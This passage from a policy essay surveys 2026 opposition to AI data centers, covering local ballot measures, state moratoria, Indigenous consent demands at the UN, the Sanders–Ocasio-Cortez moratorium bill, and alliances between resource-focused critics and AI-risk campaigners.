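Chip regulation is practical largely because so few companies make the chips, and it would become harder if governments broke up those companies or paid for new rivals. An agency that could cut off anyone's computing power would itself be very powerful, and a government might use it against its critics. People who mainly fear losing control of AI may accept that risk, but those more worried about concentrated control have good reason to hesitate.

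The same registry could help critics of extraction if it also recorded where the metals came from. Nobody can yet say how much mining is due to AI, and it would be easier to question a few chip makers than thousands of mines.

### Forty votes out of 41

American companies have been losing many disputes over data centers, which suggests that they have limited control over the land, water and power they need. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. For the second quarter of 2025, S&P Global reported 20 projects worth about $100 billion from the same tracker, which an AI security firm runs. The number of projects nearly quadrupled while their total value rose by less than a third, so opponents were apparently taking on smaller projects as well as giant ones. The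 totals don't separate cancellations from delays, which may last only a few months.

Voters started to decide the matter directly in 2026:

- In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to restrict future projects by about two to one, as Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, reported. Business groups challenged the measure in court, and a huge data center for Oracle and OpenAI was already under construction there.
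- In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member up for election who had backed a $6 billion data center, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* (2026).
- In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently, with 88 percent in favor. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* gives the count as 10,321 to 1,362.

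*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 local measures on November 3 went against data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that favored them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. In Grove City, Ohio, a developer now needs voters' approval for any project that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

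The score of 40 to 1 slightly overstates the opposition, because nine of the 40 measures were non-binding and four concerned plots of land in a single Ohio town. Places that hold such votes also usually have an angry dispute already. But opposition isn't confined to those places. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

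Most of these voters were probably not thinking about superintelligence. Trapnell lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. Spotlight PA (2026) includes "existential fears about AI", light pollution and greenhouse gases among the reasons people turn up to local fights, but ballots don't record voters' reasons.

The AI Now guide warns that local moratoria may push projects into places with weaker protections, and recommends acting across a whole state or region. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counts 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it would have blocked a data center in a town that had lost its mill.

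New York went further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on permits for new large data centers. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes her on utility bills and natural resources, and notes that the largest data centers had not been going to New York, so the order affected the industry less than a similar one in Virginia would have.

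Some residents have to fight a plant that is already running. In Boxtown, the Memphis neighborhood near Elon Musk's AI company, a community group began its own air monitoring and the NAACP sued. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* uses this example to argue for better public information. Disclosure would help residents make their case, but they would still need a regulator or court willing to act on it.

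### Consent in Geneva

In July 2026, Indigenous leaders took similar complaints to a Geneva meeting of the United Nations Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory body. Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) reports that delegates asked for data center projects to follow the principle of free, prior and informed consent, under which a community gets full information before work begins and can refuse without pressure. Rochelle Diver, of the International Indian Treaty Council, called for support for a moratorium.

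The delegates also wanted data use to require consent. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026) says that consent "cannot be reduced to simply clicking a box", because the knowledge belongs to a community and one member can't sign it away. The caucus wants decisions to follow customary law, and it wants funding for technology that communities control. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that experts at another UN forum in April asked governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining connected with data centers. Most American moratoria don't cover mining.

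The UN body can't compel anyone, and results so far depend on how much authority a community has at home. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians govern their own land and have passed moratoria. Tulsa's city council paused data center construction in March, after a Meta project worth more than $1 billion divided residents. In Brazil, the Anacé people asked federal authorities in 2025 to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data center, saying nobody had properly consulted them, but their request had made no progress by July 2026.

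A community's right to consent also includes the right to accept a project. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta plans a 650-megawatt data center powered by an idle power plant, and will own 51 percent of the data center. This is hard to call extraction, since the community stands to receive much of the profit. Rikap's point still applies, though, because if only one or two cloud companies could rent a building that size, they might dictate terms to its majority owner.

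### A bill that cites both dangers

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* of March 2026 addressed both resource use and loss of control. The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", the question in a 2023 open letter of whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. They also mention a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Job losses come up more often than either resource use or loss of control.

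The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The government would have to review AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and would have to create union jobs. Affected communities would get a veto. The Nation described this as a six-month moratorium, which is the length of the pause requested in the 2023 letter, but the bill sets no end date.

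The bill would leave gaps for anyone worried about loss of control. Existing data centers could keep running, so a company could train a stronger model on the chips it already had. A review before release would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The bill does ban exporting chips for AI use to countries without comparable laws. That would discourage companies from moving abroad, though it wouldn't stop a country that makes its own chips.

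Critics of extraction would find different gaps in the bill. It doesn't mention mines, and its labor conditions cover the people who build and run an American data center but not the annotators in Nairobi. It does require quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, emissions and wages, which would settle many of the disputes over numbers.

Supporters of a data center moratorium use the word "existential" for different things. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". In the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm" to society after listing surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Group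 Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* had already applied the word to towns short of water and power. This vagueness makes it easier for them to support the bill together, but they could disagree sharply about when to lift the moratorium.

The proposed moratorium on AI data centers is unlikely to matter soon. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WRTV, gave the bill little chance of passing either chamber.

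### Alliances so far

Outside Congress, the two concerns have mostly attracted separate alliances. In June, more than 520 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium on very large data centers. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform among them. The campaign grew out of local work, and Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) credits one member with helping to stop at least a dozen projects in Indiana.

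A broader group had formed in March, when the conservative strategist Steve Bannon joined progressives, labor unions and faith groups in signing a declaration of 34 principles. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists the declaration's five themes, which include keeping humans in charge and, separately, avoiding concentration of power. The signatories thus recognized both fears about control, but none of the themes was water, energy or mining. Signing a declaration is a small commitment, and it is unclear whether the signatories have campaigned together since.

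PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, says lawmakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". One member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but couldn't act without public support. Opponents of data centers have public support, at least in the United States, but most of their local victories don't restrict what companies train elsewhere.

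A company could also divide data center neighbors from PauseAI fairly cheaply. In March, technology executives went to Washington and promised to pay for the electricity their data centers use. If a company kept that promise, cooled its servers without evaporating water and built far from homes, many neighbors would have little left to object to, but PauseAI would object as much as before.
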